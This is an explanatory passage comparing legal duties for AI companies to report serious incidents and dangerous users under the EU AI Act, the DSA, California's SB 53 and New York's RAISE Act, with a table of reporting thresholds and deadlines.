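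US law doesn't clearly settle when an AI company must tell the police about a dangerous user. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more lawsuits to define that responsibility, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026). Newer laws require reports of certain incidents to regulators, but their reporting thresholds differ widely.

| Rule | Who reports | Least harm to people that counts | Deadline |
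|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Depends on severity |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | One death or serious harm to one person's health, on the Act's definition | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | One injury if someone steals the model or it escapes control; otherwise about fifty deaths | 15 days |
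| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Largely as in California | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |

California's threshold excludes nearly all the cases discussed here. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law covers "catastrophic risk" only above fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall well short of that. A single injury is enough in some circumstances, such as the theft of a model's weights, but not when a customer uses a chatbot to stalk someone. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets members of the public report incidents to the state, but only incidents that meet the same definition. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* requires faster reporting of a similar list of incidents.

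These laws are meant to address disasters, so they deliberately leave out small scams such as a fake water bill. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics also complain that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the spread of disinformation and the reinforcement of racism and sexism.

The European definition comes much closer to covering small, local harms. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to one person's health or to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. In one of the guidance's examples, a doctor relies on a wrong medical analysis from an AI system, and the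 patient is harmed as a result.

That example involves a mistake by the system. A chatbot that writes a convincing letter for a fraudster has worked as designed, so it is less clear that the definition covers his crime. The loss of one reconnection fee would also probably not count as serious harm to property. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and misuse alone doesn't make a chatbot high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

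The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Those that sign the EU's code of practice agree to track, document and report these incidents, and to take corrective action. Signing is voluntary, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but it is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act. Harm to a single stalking victim might qualify as a serious incident if it seriously affected her health and the company learned of its model's part in it.

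The DSA has a still lower threshold, because Article 18 requires hosting services to notify the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens even one person's life or safety. The European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services adopts good practices* announces advice on how to do this. How far the article applies to private conversations with a chatbot is less certain, since the DSA was written mainly for services that store or publish what users post.

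All these duties begin when a company discovers or suspects something, so they don't help find the small operations it never notices. Lowering the thresholds to cover every AI-assisted fraud would overwhelm regulators, because England and Wales alone have an estimated 4.5 million frauds a year. Regulators could instead require each company to report annual figures on small cases, including how many complaints it received from non-customers, how many led it to an account, and how long the victims waited.
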